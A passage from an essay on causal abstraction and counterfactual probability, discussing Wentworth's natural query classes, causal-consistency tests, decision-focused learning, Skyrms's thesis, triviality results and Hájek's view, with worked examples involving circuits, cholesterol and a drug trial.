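In the original post, Wentworth says that the choice of questions is mainly a property of the map, but with "a big catch". The catch is that some sets of questions need much less information than others. For a circuit with a supply and 20 resistors, a wiring diagram and one number for each part are enough to calculate the voltage and current anywhere. If somebody swaps a resistor or adjusts the supply, an engineer changes one number and calculates again. If each resistor can have any of 10 values, this method covers 10²⁰ different circuits without requiring the position of any electron.

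Wentworth contrasts this with a set of questions in which a few are about voltages, a few about the masses of components, and a few about the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by 3. The masses can't be worked out from the resistances, and neither helps with the protons. A gram of copper wire contains about 2.7 × 10²³ protons, and losing one atom, with its 29 protons, changes the remainder. Finding the remainder would therefore require an exact count of the atoms, which wouldn't help answer the questions about voltages.

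He says the first set is a natural class of queries and the second is not. He also thinks the available information affects which questions people ask, since nobody who cared about the protons could find out the remainder. FactorialCode agrees that different questions need different models, and points out that a circuit's mass and size matter for most questions in mechanical design but not for most in electrical design.

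### Intervening and simplifying in either order

A simplified model has to be right about interventions as well as about what normally happens. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a test for this. It uses two translations. The first, τ, turns each state of a detailed model into a state of the simplified one. The second, ω, turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simplified one. The simplified model passes if, for every intervention *i* under consideration,

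τ(result of *i* in the detailed model) = result of ω(*i*) in the simplified model

Intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding intervention on the simplified model. If chance plays a part, both results are probability distributions. Rubenstein and colleagues also require every intervention on the simplified model to correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that it can be carried out.

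Suppose two taps fill two basins. Tap A sends 70% of its water into the first basin and 30% into the second, while tap B sends 20% into the first and 80% into the second. The simplified model has only two variables, the total flow from the taps and the total flow into the basins, and sets them equal. If we set tap A to 6 litres a minute and tap B to 4, each basin receives 5, for a total of 10. The simplified model adds the two tap flows and also gives 10. The answers agree for all other settings too, so the model can leave out which tap the water comes from.

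Now suppose half the water from tap B misses the basins. With 6 litres a minute from A and 4 from B, the basins receive 8. With 4 from A and 6 from B, they receive 7. Both settings give a total flow of 10, so a model that contains only the totals cannot predict both results correctly. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for averages. In a linear model, one can replace the causes with their average and the effects with theirs if each cause contributes the same total amount to the effects, however it divides that amount among them.

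### Setting total cholesterol to 200

Researchers used to think that total cholesterol helped determine the risk of heart disease. To study this, they put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some of these experiments found that higher cholesterol made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues explain the conflict by citing a consensus that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, increases the risk and another, HDL, reduces it. A diet can raise total cholesterol by raising either kind, so its effect on the risk depends on which one it raises.

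Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 130 and an HDL level of 50. Ignoring other kinds of cholesterol, his total is 180. His risk of heart disease, in per cent, is

risk = 10 + 0.1(LDL − 130) − 0.1(HDL − 50)

In an example with invented numbers, a patient's risk is now 10%, and his doctor wants to know what it would be if she set his total cholesterol to 200.

| How the total reaches 200 | LDL | HDL | Risk |
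|---|---|---|---|
| Only LDL rises | 150 | 50 | 12% |
| Both rise equally | 140 | 60 | 10% |
| Only HDL rises | 130 | 70 | 8% |

The question has no single answer because the risk depends on how she does it, so E(risk | do(total = 200)) has no definite value. But E(risk | total = 200), the risk she should expect on learning that a stranger has a total of 200, does have one. If three-quarters of people with that total have the levels in the first row and a quarter have those in the last, the stranger's risk is 11%.

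Spirtes and Scheines use a similar example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, where setting total cholesterol to "medium" gives a risk of either 80% or 10%. They point out that a randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. It would produce one figure, without showing that another diet could have the same effect on total cholesterol and a completely different effect on the patients. They think it would be better to report the whole range or answer "can't tell".

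In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk of heart disease, so total cholesterol is now a good variable for predicting it. But the example also includes another disease that depends only on HDL, and its risk at a medium total is still either 20% or 90%. Whether the simplification works therefore depends on which disease is being predicted.

Whether a model can use total cholesterol without separating LDL from HDL also depends on which interventions are possible. If the only diet the doctor can prescribe raises LDL and leaves HDL unchanged, then setting this patient's total cholesterol to 200 always gives a risk of 12%. Rubenstein and colleagues say that their own examples would also stop passing the test if more interventions were allowed.

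Some interventions may be possible but unlikely. *Approximate Causal Abstractions* extends the test to models that are only roughly right. A comment under *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth's review of this work, explains that one can give each detailed intervention a probability and take an average. Temperature is a good summary of the air in a room because people don't usually change it by freezing one half and burning the other, which would make the summary misleading. Likewise, if a quarter of the diets that bring the patient's total to 200 work through LDL and the rest through HDL, the doctor can predict a risk of 9%. Her prediction will be off by 3 percentage points for the LDL diets and by 1 for the HDL diets.

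### When the test is too easy

The test of whether one model simplifies another is only as demanding as its list of interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that if the only intervention on the list is leaving the system alone, and the background conditions are certain, two unrelated models can each count as a simplification of the other. Each model then reaches only one state, so the translation only has to match those two states.

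Translating interventions from one model to another can also hide a difference between the models. Suppose that in one model a switch controls a lamp, and in another the two are unconnected but somebody always sets both to "on" or both to "off". We can translate "set the switch" in the first model as "set the switch and the lamp" in the second. The models then make the same predictions for every intervention on the list, although only one has a causal link between the switch and the lamp.

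Beckers and Halpern respond with stricter definitions. The translation of states must determine the translation of interventions, and the detailed and simplified models must agree whatever the probabilities of the background conditions. In the strictest versions, every intervention on the simplified variables must also have a detailed counterpart. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that the objection about probabilities does not apply to its framework, which imposes the agreement independently of those probabilities.

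Some useful models fail the strict test. One of Beckers and Halpern's examples describes an object near the ground by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh, instead of its mass, speed and height. Suppose one object has a mass of 1 kg, a speed of 2 m/s and a height of 4 m, and another has 4 kg, 1 m/s and 1 m. Both have 2 joules of kinetic energy and about 39 joules of potential energy, so they are the same in the simplified model. If we set the mass of each to 2 kg without changing its speed or height, the first has 4 joules of kinetic energy and the second has 1. The simplified model can't predict this difference. Beckers and Halpern still consider it sensible and useful as long as nobody changes the mass on its own.

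They think a simplification will usually work by sorting the detailed variables into groups and replacing each group with one variable, as in the taps example. They conjectured that, apart from some technical exceptions, every simplification that passes their strong test has this form. Wentworth doubted this in his review. His first counterexample, which treated a fluid as a simplification of its particles, did not work, and he offered another. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also gives examples that pass the strong test without grouping variables this way. If these examples are sound, a model can be simplified correctly in more ways than the conjecture allows.

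### The thermostat

In *Cartographic Processes*, Wentworth suggests that feedback control can also make a simplified causal model right. In his example of a thermostat, the heater and the room's temperature affect each other in a loop, but people use a simpler model in which turning the dial makes the room warmer.

Suppose the room warms by 0.2° a minute when the heater is on and cools by 0.1° a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room is 0.2° colder than the dial setting, and off when it is 0.2° warmer. The room is at 20° and somebody turns the dial to 22°. The heater runs for 11 minutes, until the room reaches 22.2°, and then switches on and off to keep the temperature between 21.8° and 22.2°. The simplified model is a single equation:

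room temperature = dial setting

If we set the dial to 22°, work through the loop and ignore everything except the final temperature, we get about 22°. The simplified model gives 22° immediately. It also correctly predicts that the dial won't move if somebody brings in a stove and heats the room to 25°. Wentworth says it would be wrong to model the later change in temperature as the cause of somebody turning the dial, or to treat the two as unconnected.

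Ruby thought an election was a similar case. A candidate chooses a platform by predicting how people will vote, which can make it look as if the later votes cause the earlier choice. If somebody stuffed the ballot boxes on polling day, the platform would be the same, so an arrow from the votes to the platform would give the wrong answer.

The thermostat model can't predict the temperature five minutes after somebody turns the dial, or how much fuel the heater will use. It also fails if somebody unplugs the heater, or if the weather is too cold for the heater to keep up. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a similarly limited result for certain linear systems that settle down over time. A simplified model can correctly predict where these systems will settle after an intervention, even though it leaves out how they get there.

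This helps answer Ruby's complaint that a current source is really a voltage source that keeps adjusting itself. Wentworth accepted the description but replied that a voltage supply is no more basic, because it also depends on two-way causation, in this case between charges and electromagnetic fields. Ruby's point does show where the simplified model fails, since a real current source can supply only a limited voltage. If a 1 mA source has a limit of 10 V, it behaves as the model predicts with any resistor up to 10 kΩ. With a 20 kΩ resistor, the model predicts 20 V and 1 mA, but the source can deliver at most 10 V and 0.5 mA.

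*Cartographic Processes* ends with an informal conjecture that whenever the underlying causal structure makes a simplified causal model right, some combination of grouping and control explains why. If this is correct, people can't draw arrows wherever they like. An arrow from the dial to the temperature, for example, is right only because somebody installed a device that makes the temperature depend on the dial.

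### Parameters that a policy does not need

The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that a government may need only some combination of the parameters in an economic model to predict the effect of a particular policy, and that it may be able to find this combination without knowing the individual parameters. James Heckman later called this Marschak's maxim.

For example, suppose that when the price of umbrellas rises by £1, people want to buy *b* thousand fewer a week and manufacturers want to sell *d* thousand more. If the government puts a tax of £1 on each umbrella, weekly sales fall by bd/(b + d) thousand, and the price that buyers pay rises by d/(b + d) pounds. Here are three markets that differ in *b* and *d*:

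| *b* | *d* | Fall in sales after the tax | Rise in the price buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 50p |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1,000 | 67p |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 33p |

If the government only wants to know how far sales will fall, it doesn't matter which of these markets it is dealing with. It can look at what happened to sales the last time the tax changed, provided nothing else changed and people will respond in the same way again. (Lucas's argument about inflation shows that they may not.)

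If the government also wants to know how much of the tax will fall on buyers, it needs both combinations. Dividing the first by the second gives *b*, and the government can then work out *d*. In this small model, answering just these two questions requires every parameter.

### Models trained for a decision

Marschak's government can ignore the separate values of *b* and *d* because they don't affect the answer to its question. It is harder to decide what to leave out when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because somebody has to choose where it will be wrong. People usually fit such a model by making its predictions as close to the data as possible. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed instead fitting it to minimise the regret of the decisions that follow from its predictions, an approach known as decision-focused learning.

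Suppose a driver can take either a motorway or a back road that always takes 30 minutes. The motorway time depends on the traffic level, from 0 to 4, and all five levels are equally common. Her model of the motorway time has to be a straight line. Least squares, the usual way to fit one, gives 6 + 15.5 × traffic. Another line, 10 + 8 × traffic, has nearly twice the total squared error.

| Traffic | Actual minutes on the motorway | Least-squares line | Line fitted to the decision |
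|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 21.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 37 | 26 |
| 3 | 35 | 52.5 | 34 |
| 4 | 90 | 68 | 42 |

If she uses the least-squares line, she avoids the motorway when the traffic is at level 2, which adds 10 minutes to her trip on those days, or 2 minutes a day on average. With the other line, she always makes the right choice. It badly underestimates the motorway time in the heaviest traffic, but its estimate of 42 minutes is still longer than the 30 minutes the alternative route takes.

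Fitting a model by minimising regret directly is hard, because a small change to the line usually leaves every decision the same but occasionally reverses one. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a substitute that is easier to minimise and is never less than the regret. In their tests on choosing routes and investments, it helped most when the model had the wrong form, as the straight line does here.

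The drawback appears when the decision changes. Suppose the back road closes and the only alternative to the motorway takes 50 minutes. A driver using the line fitted to the first decision now takes the motorway in the heaviest traffic and loses 40 minutes, an average of 8 minutes a day. If she uses the least-squares line, she chooses wrongly only at level 3, where she loses 15 minutes, an average of 3 minutes a day.

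A third line, −10 + 18 × traffic, would have led to the right choice in every case, before and after the road closed, even though it predicts that the motorway takes −10 minutes when empty. But it and the line the driver used both had a regret of zero on the first decision, so she had no reason to prefer this line unless she knew in advance that she might face the second decision.

### Who chooses the query class

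All of these methods begin with a set of questions or interventions that somebody has to choose. Rubenstein and colleagues say there is no such thing as a "correct" model, and they give no criterion for choosing among the simplifications that pass their test. Beckers and Halpern say it is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder" which differences are inessential.

Wentworth tries to limit this subjectivity by claiming that some classes are natural. Shmi replied that abstractions are natural for some people and not for others. On this view, what people call the joints of reality exist only in the map.

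Shmi's reply doesn't undermine the more modest part of the claim, that 21 numbers and a wiring diagram are enough to answer every question about the circuit's voltages and currents. This is a fact about the circuit, so even someone who cares about the number of protons modulo 3 has to accept it, though it gives her no reason to care about voltages instead.

It is also hard to define a natural class by how little information it needs. A class that contains only the question of whether the circuit has a battery needs less information than Wentworth's example. He presumably means that a natural class contains many questions relative to the information needed to answer them, but then whether a class is natural depends on how we count questions. We could ask for the voltage at a million points along one wire, and the answers would all be practically the same. He does not explain in his post how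 to count such questions.

Even two complete descriptions of the same system can suggest different counterfactuals. Spirtes points out in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that whether an action counts as an intervention on a variable depends on which other variables are in the model. Suppose one particle is at position 0 on a line and another is at position 4. We could describe them by their two positions, or by the position of the first and the gap between them. Each description contains all the information in the other. But if we set the first particle's position to 2 and leave the other variable alone, the second particle stays at 4 if that variable is its position and moves to 6 if it is the gap.

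The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives a similar example in a reply under *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. A switch moves a lever, which opens a duct. Moving the switch affects the duct if the lever is still connected to it, but not if we imagine the lever staying where it is. To solve this, Gallow proposes two variables for the switch, one of which has a value only if the lever is connected. People's usual assumptions about a system influence which variable they talk about.

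The usefulness of counterfactuals does not settle which variables to hold fixed. The word "chair" is useful, but that doesn't determine whether a bar stool is a chair, and people can manage with different answers. Similarly, a patient and his doctor could mean different things by "if your total cholesterol were 200", and each meaning might suit somebody's purpose.

Still, the choice of variables doesn't seem to be entirely a matter of taste. The same blog post describes an event called "Xanthippe's widowing", which takes place wherever Xanthippe is when her husband Socrates dies. This event occurs exactly when Socrates dies, so equations that make either one depend on the other seem to hold, but neither event causes the other. A theory of causal models apparently needs a rule to exclude such artificial variables. Gallow replied that his theory is compatible with requiring variables to be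 natural, but this leaves open what makes a variable natural.

An agent's abilities also limit which questions are worth asking. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Charlie Steiner agreed that turning a knob is probably an objectively better option to consider than choosing the location of each atom, for something that deals with the world roughly as a human does. Another commenter observed that all fires need oxygen, but people usually blame the dropped match because they look for causes that vary and that they can control. The same commenter imagined a coroner who finds that arsenic caused a man's death and a judge who finds that his wife caused it. Both can be right because they have different purposes.

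Usefulness constrains an agent's answers much more than its choice of questions. An electrician's list of resistances and a scrap dealer's list of weights may have no numbers in common, even though both match the same circuit. But if both people want to know what current will flow after a particular swap, and they specify what stays the same, they can't give different answers and both be right.

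## How coherence and chance constrain counterfactual probabilities

Two people can ask exactly the same question and still give different answers if neither knows what would happen. Suppose two doctors wonder whether a patient would recover if he took a certain drug. One puts the probability at 60% and the other at 78%. If counterfactuals belong to the map, it might seem that neither doctor can be wrong.

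The same worry arises about ordinary probability. Many people hold that a probability is only somebody's degree of belief, but this doesn't let them believe whatever they like. Someone who gives rain a probability of 70% has to give a dry day 30%, and can't think that rain with thunder is more likely than rain. These coherence rules exclude many combinations of beliefs, though they don't determine how likely rain is.

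Chris Leong, who has written a series of posts about counterfactuals, regards them as human constructions. He compares them to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every part. Whether it is still the same ship depends on what we decide "the same ship" means, and more than one definition could be useful. Given the exact state of the universe, an agent can make only one decision, so Leong doesn't expect to find a single true definition of counterfactuals either. He prefers to ask which definitions help with which problems.

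Abram Demski replied that counterfactuals may be subjective in the way probabilities are, but still constrained. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that anyone inventing probability theory would have made a mistake by looking for the objectively correct belief in every situation, and that it was better to leave the beliefs open and find the few rules that separate coherent beliefs from incoherent ones. Leong thought their views were closer than this suggested, since he also considers some definitions more natural than others.

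### When the condition comes true

The weakest rule Demski proposes is that supposing what is actually so must return what actually happens. He writes C(A|B) for the claim that A would be so if B were. The rule is then:

C(A|B) and B together imply A

For example, an engineer believes that if she fits the 2 kΩ resistor, the meter will read 1 mA. She fits it and the meter reads 0.5 mA, so she has to give up the belief. Demski says a counterfactual hypothesis "sticks its neck out". When its condition is an action, the agent can test the hypothesis by taking that action. But the rule doesn't constrain a belief whose condition never comes true.

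To see how much freedom this leaves, suppose there are two equally common types of patient. With the drug, the first type recovers with a chance of 0.9 and the second with a chance of 0.3. Medical records don't show who belongs to which type, but doctors pick up on the difference at the bedside, and give the drug to 80% of the first type and 20% of the second. Out of 1,000 patients, one would expect these numbers:

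| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Would have recovered with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Second type | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
| All | 500 | 390 (78%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

A researcher who has only the records sees that 390 of the 500 treated patients recovered. Under Demski's rule, she must accept this but can believe anything about how the other 500 would have fared with the drug. She can coherently say that 39% of all patients would recover with it if she thinks none of the other 500 would have recovered, or 89% if she thinks all of them would have.

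### Skyrms's thesis

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a much stronger constraint, which ties counterfactuals to chances. Write A □→ C for "if A were so, C would be so", and let π stand for each hypothesis about what the chances are. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, states the thesis roughly as follows:

P(A □→ C) = Σ P(the chances are π) × π(C | A)

The agent works out the chance of C given A under each hypothesis, then averages these chances, weighting each by how probable she thinks its hypothesis is. For a patient of unknown type, the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

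The conditional probability that a patient recovered, given that he took the drug, is 78%. This is higher than the 60% probability that he would recover *if he were to take* it, because taking the drug is evidence that a patient belongs to the first type. The 78% figure is the right one for a different sort of conditional, "if he took the drug, he recovered." According to a thesis named after Robert Stalnaker, the probability of "if A is so, C is so" is the probability of C given A. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, gives the example of drawing a card. To judge how likely it is to be a diamond if it's red, you work out what proportion of the red cards are diamonds.

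The second figure is the right one for setting a policy. If a hospital gives the drug to everyone, it should expect 450 recoveries among 500 patients of the first type and 150 among 500 of the second, or 60% overall. Suppose a rival drug cures 70% of both types. A hospital that relied on the 78% would choose the first drug for everyone and lose about 100 recoveries in every 1,000 patients.

An insurer who learns only that a patient took the drug under the old practice should still assign recovery a probability of 78%. Fusco's *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* describes a similar case with two coins from the same factory. Either each coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads or each has a 0.1 chance, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If you toss the first coin and it lands heads, this is evidence that the coins favour heads, and the probability that the second will land heads rises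 from 0.5 to 0.82. If you instead place the first coin heads up, you learn nothing about the coins' bias, and the probability stays at 0.5.

Under Skyrms's thesis, people can still disagree about the probability of the counterfactual. Someone who thinks the first type is rarer will put it below 60%, and someone who learns that a particular patient did *not* take the drug should lower it to 42%, because that patient is probably of the second type. These disagreements are about the patients, and evidence can settle them. If two people agree about the chances, the thesis implies that they must also agree about the probability of the counterfactual.

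The thesis also depends on which chances one uses. Suppose chance settles a patient's type on the first day of the illness, and the doctors decide about the drug on the second. On the first morning, the chance that he will recover given that he takes the drug is 0.78, because the doctors' later choice will depend on his type. To get 0.6, one has to use the chances on the second day. Bradley's statement of the thesis therefore uses the chances at the time the condition is settled, or just before. Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, argues against using conditional chances at all, and would instead use the chance that C would have on the supposition that A. That sounds right for the patients, but knowing what the chance would be if a patient took the drug already requires some counterfactual knowledge.

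### A coin that has already landed

In a case philosophers call Morgenbesser's coin, somebody offers you a bet that a fair coin will land heads. You decline, and the coin lands heads. Most people would agree that you would have won if you had bet, since betting wouldn't have affected the toss. But the chance of heads was one half, so Skyrms's thesis gives this counterfactual a probability of only one half.

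Bradley adds a version in which you do bet, and win. Someone unaware of this says that you would have won if you had bet. You would naturally agree, but the thesis gives the remark a probability of one half. That violates Demski's rule, because the condition and the outcome are both true. Leong had suspected that the rule was either trivial or circular, but it can't be trivial if a leading theory of counterfactuals violates it.

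One could defend the thesis by saying that when a process is truly chancy, its actual outcome is no evidence of how it would have turned out otherwise. Dorothy Edgington objected that this encourages magical thinking. The winner of a lottery with 10,000 tickets might be glad she rubbed her rabbit's foot, because otherwise she would have lost. On this defence, she is almost certainly right about that. Edgington suggested updating the old chances on later events if they affect the chance of the outcome and do not depend causally on the condition. This gives the right answer for the lottery and the missed bet. But even when somebody tossed the coin and it landed heads, her method doesn't let us say that it would have landed heads if tossed, because the landing depends on the toss.

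Bradley's own proposal is to defer to an imaginary expert who makes no mistakes in reasoning and, at each moment, knows everything that it is physically possible to know. The probability of a counterfactual is then what you expect the expert's conditional degree of belief to be:

P(A □→ C) = E[ Ex(C | A) ]

Before the toss, even the expert can only give heads a probability of one half. Afterwards she knows the coin landed heads, so she is certain that a bet on heads would have won. She also knows each patient's type, so she learns nothing new about a patient from a doctor's decision to give him the drug. She gives recovery the same probability, 0.9 or 0.3 depending on his type, whether she learns that he took the drug or supposes that he did. We don't know his type, so we average the two probabilities and get 0.6 again.

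The expert has to condition on things she knows to be false, such as your having made the bet. The usual definition of P(C | A) divides by the probability of A, which is zero here. Bradley answers that other definitions of conditional probability allow for this, and that in his examples it's easy to see what the expert would think. In one of them, an investor gets rich from housing while ostrich futures do badly. The expert knows he got rich, but she also knows he could only have got rich from ostrich futures if they had done well, so she doesn't think he would have got rich by buying them instead. This is plausible, but it relies on her judgement that the market would have done the same whatever he bought, which is causal knowledge that the definition can't supply.

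Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, describes a harder case. A cat spends the night in one of two laboratory rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation is 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2, and in the morning the cat walks out unharmed. The probability that it would have survived in room 2 is clearly higher than the original 2% chance, because it may well have been in room 2. If both rooms were equally likely to begin with, its survival makes room 2 twice as likely as room 1. The probability is then two-thirds that it survived in room 2, and one-third that it was in room 1 and would have had a 2% chance in room 2. That comes to about 67%. Bradley's rule gives the same figure if the radiation doesn't depend on where the cat is, because the expert knows whether room 2 was safe that night.

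In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes (2024) rejects the intuition about Morgenbesser's coin, and with it Demski's rule. When you were deciding whether to bet, nothing settled how the coin would land, so a probability of one half was the best guide to that bet, as it is to the next. Fernandes suspects that we regret the missed bet because we are used to cases where someone could have known the outcome in advance.

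Skyrms, Bradley and Fernandes all give a probability of one half before the toss, and would give the same for another toss tomorrow. They disagree only about a bet on the past toss, which nobody can make any more, so usefulness gives little reason to prefer one view over the others.

### Whether these are probabilities of anything being true

Around 2010, Rachael Briggs, Robert Williams and Hannes Leitgeb independently offered proofs that the 60% can't be the probability that the claim "the patient would recover if he took the drug" is true, although that seems the natural way to read it. They built on David Lewis's 1976 argument against the same idea about ordinary "if" sentences. The proofs are called triviality results because they aim to show that the idea works only for people with absurdly simple beliefs.

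Briggs's proof uses a close relative of Skyrms's thesis, on which, once you know the chances, the probability that C would follow A is the probability of C given A. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient is of the first type and has an even chance of getting the drug. The patient's chance of recovery is 0.9 with the drug and 0.2 without it, so the overall probability of recovery is 0.55. Let X be the claim that the patient would recover if he took the drug. The probability of X should be 0.9.

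Now consider what the doctor should think after learning how the patient fared. If she knows he recovered, then the probability that he recovered given that he took the drug is 1, so X is certain. If she knows he didn't recover, X has a probability of 0. Her present probability for X must be the average of these, weighted by how likely she is to learn each:

0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55

But it was supposed to be 0.9. In general, the proof would make any such counterfactual exactly as probable as its consequent, whatever its condition.

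Schwarz answers that the thesis doesn't apply to someone who has learned the outcome, as the coin and the cat already show. A patient who recovered may have done so without the drug, so it isn't certain that he would have recovered with it. The 0.55 probability of recovery is made up of 0.45 from taking the drug and 0.10 from going without it. If recovery without the drug is no evidence about what the drug would have done, X has a probability of (0.45 + 0.9 × 0.10)/0.55, or about 0.98, after a recovery. By the same method, X has a probability of 0.8 if he did not recover. The weighted average is then 0.9, as it should be, which removes the contradiction.

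Leitgeb gives a shorter proof, which involves someone who knows every fact about the world. She knows whether X is true, so she must give it a probability of 0 or 1, but the chance of recovery given the drug is 0.9. Schwarz replies that she also knows how every chance process turned out, so the thesis doesn't apply here either.

Williams argues about the chances themselves, using Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that if you know the chance of something is *x*, you should believe it to degree *x*. Schwarz shows that Williams's assumptions lead to contradictions even without counterfactuals. The principle implies that the true chances assign probability 1 to being the true chances. But chances are also supposed to change by updating on what has happened, and such updating never lowers a probability of 1. Today's chances would therefore still have to assign probability 1 to yesterday's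 being the true chances, even though the chances have changed. Schwarz concludes that the principle needs repair, and that the repaired version blocks Williams's proof.

None of this explains what would make it true that an untreated patient would have recovered if treated. Lewis proved that the probability of a counterfactual can be the probability of a true-or-false claim if, for each complete way the world could be, there is exactly one way it would have been had the condition held. Schwarz adds a version of the converse, also from Lewis, that under some plausible assumptions this is possible only if there is exactly one such way. For a fair coin that nobody tossed, this requires a brute fact about how it would have landed, which physics could not reveal. Skyrms avoided the problem by offering his formula as a measure of how assertable a counterfactual is, instead of the probability that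 it is true.

Schwarz thinks brute facts of this sort are logically possible but puzzling. Knowing that the coin is fair should make us give heads a probability of exactly one half, but it's unclear why it should if the way the coin would have landed is a separate fact. He also thinks that two rational people who agree about everything non-counterfactual must arguably agree about every counterfactual. If so, the non-counterfactual facts would tightly constrain counterfactual beliefs, and Kennaway's steam engine, whose linkages were in both the map and the territory, would be a good model for the general case. But Schwarz ends by admitting that "we do not know how" the non-counterfactual facts constrain these beliefs.

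### If most counterfactuals are false

Hájek takes a harsher view of the untossed coin in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. He argues that "chanciness undermines wouldiness": there is no particular way the coin would have landed, so it is false that it would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails. He thinks this holds however biased the coin is, as long as tails is possible.

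Hájek argues that a high chance of something never makes it true that it would happen. Suppose a coin would have landed heads because its chance of heads was 0.999999. If it were tossed 100 million times, the same reasoning would apply to each toss, so every toss would land heads. But the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and a coin this biased should still produce about 100 tails. Since at least one tail is overwhelmingly likely, the same reasoning also implies that the tosses would *not* all land heads. Requiring a chance higher than 0.999999 doesn't avoid the contradiction, because it arises again with a more biased coin and more tosses.

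If quantum mechanics is right, almost everything involves some chance. There is a minute chance that a person who jumped would not come down, so Hájek says it is false that she would come down. By the same reasoning, the engineer's prediction that a 2 kΩ resistor would draw 0.5 mA must also be false. Hájek allows that such claims are still perfectly acceptable to say, and thinks we mistake their acceptability for truth.

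Fernandes avoids the conclusion by putting the chance inside the counterfactual. Strictly speaking, if someone tossed the coin, it would have a 0.999999 probability of landing heads. "It would land heads" is an approximation that we can treat as roughly true. This means we can no longer freely combine such claims. In a long enough series, it is roughly true of each toss that it would land heads, but not that all of them would.

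If Hájek is right, usefulness can't require that all of a map's plain counterfactuals be true, because hardly any map would meet that standard. It also wouldn't help an agent to believe counterfactuals in proportion to how likely they are to be true. On his view, it is false that a patient of the first type would recover with the drug, and the same claim is false of a patient of the second type. A doctor who therefore gave both claims a probability of zero couldn't tell which patient needed the drug more. Moss (2023), in *A synthesis view of counterfactuals*, similarly objects that theories like Hájek's don't fit the probabilities people actually give to counterfactuals.

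The doctor's map has to match the two chances, 0.9 and 0.3. Hájek (2025) himself argues for basing the theory of counterfactuals on conditional chances instead of on the worlds most similar to ours. A map can match chances closely without being exactly right, and by the earlier bound on regret, small errors in the chances lead to little regret on any one choice, relative to what is at stake.

### What counterfactuals and chances are for

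Philosophers usually defend a theory of counterfactuals by showing that it matches our intuitions. Fernandes thinks this is the wrong test, because someone could design a theory to match them without explaining why we should care about the answers it gives. She would first identify a purpose that counterfactuals serve, then work out which method of evaluating them serves it.

She finds two uses for counterfactuals: guiding reasoning from evidence, such as working out what a friend's failure to turn up at a café suggests about her morning, and telling us what we can control. For the first use, she would take the probabilities from the latest time at which the probability of the counterfactual's condition was as close as possible to 0.5. In the drug case, that time is the first morning of the illness, when a patient's probability of getting the drug is exactly 0.5. By the second day it is 0.8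 or 0.2, depending on his type. Judged from the first morning, the probability of recovery given the drug is 0.78.

So Fernandes's method gives the figure that suits the insurer, while the hospital needs 0.6. She accepts that the two can differ. In her example, someone is so good at swatting flies that he decides to swat exactly when there is a fly in front of him. If he hadn't decided to swat, there wouldn't have been a fly, but he can't get rid of flies by deciding not to swat. She concludes that no single account of counterfactuals can serve both purposes. On this view, Skyrms's thesis, with the chances taken on the second day, is right for choosing a treatment because of what choosing requires, and someone with a different purpose has no reason to follow it.

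That justification appeals to usefulness, but it assumes that chances are worth following. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, points out that for Lewis this was part of what "chance" means. Lewis held that nobody should call a feature of the world "chance" without first showing that knowing about it could constrain rational belief. Price wants to say the same about causation: it is part of what causation is that beliefs about it should guide what an agent expects, given that she acts. He leaves open whether the point is better made about counterfactuals.

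This approach has the advantage of explaining why chances and causes should matter to anyone who has to act. But it also means that we can't separately discover that they are useful. Suppose a reliable crystal ball shows a fair coin landing heads. Lewis would say that the chance is still one half, and that this is a rare case in which one should ignore it. Ned Hall suggests counting the ball's evidence like any other, which makes the chance itself strange, and Price extends this suggestion to causation. On Hall's account, following the chances is never bad advice, but it doesn't help anyone find out what the chances are.

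Whether the drug had a stable effect on either type of patient still depends on the world, and no definition can guarantee it. If it had none, no number would have been worth using. The argument for the 60% also assumed that each type would keep recovering at the same rate if the hospital treated everyone, which is itself a counterfactual until some hospital does it. If recovery depended on attention that nurses could give to only 500 patients, fewer than 60% would recover under the policy, and nobody could have learned this from the chances observed under the old practice.

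Demski says that a theory of counterfactuals needs an account of learning, because an agent has little reason to trust its counterfactual beliefs without some guarantee that they will come to reflect what its actions really do. A simple way to learn about the drug is for the hospital to toss a coin to decide who gets it. The treated group will then contain about equal numbers of both types of patient, and about 60% of the group will recover. This gives the researcher a figure she can use, whereas with only the old records she could coherently have said anything from 39% to 89%.

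## The betting argument that counterfactual and conditional expectations must agree

Someone who gives rain a probability of 70% and no rain a probability of 40% will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She has then spent $1.10 on tickets that will pay exactly $1. A set of bets that are each acceptable to the person making them but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. Philosophers often use Dutch books to defend the coherence rules for probability.

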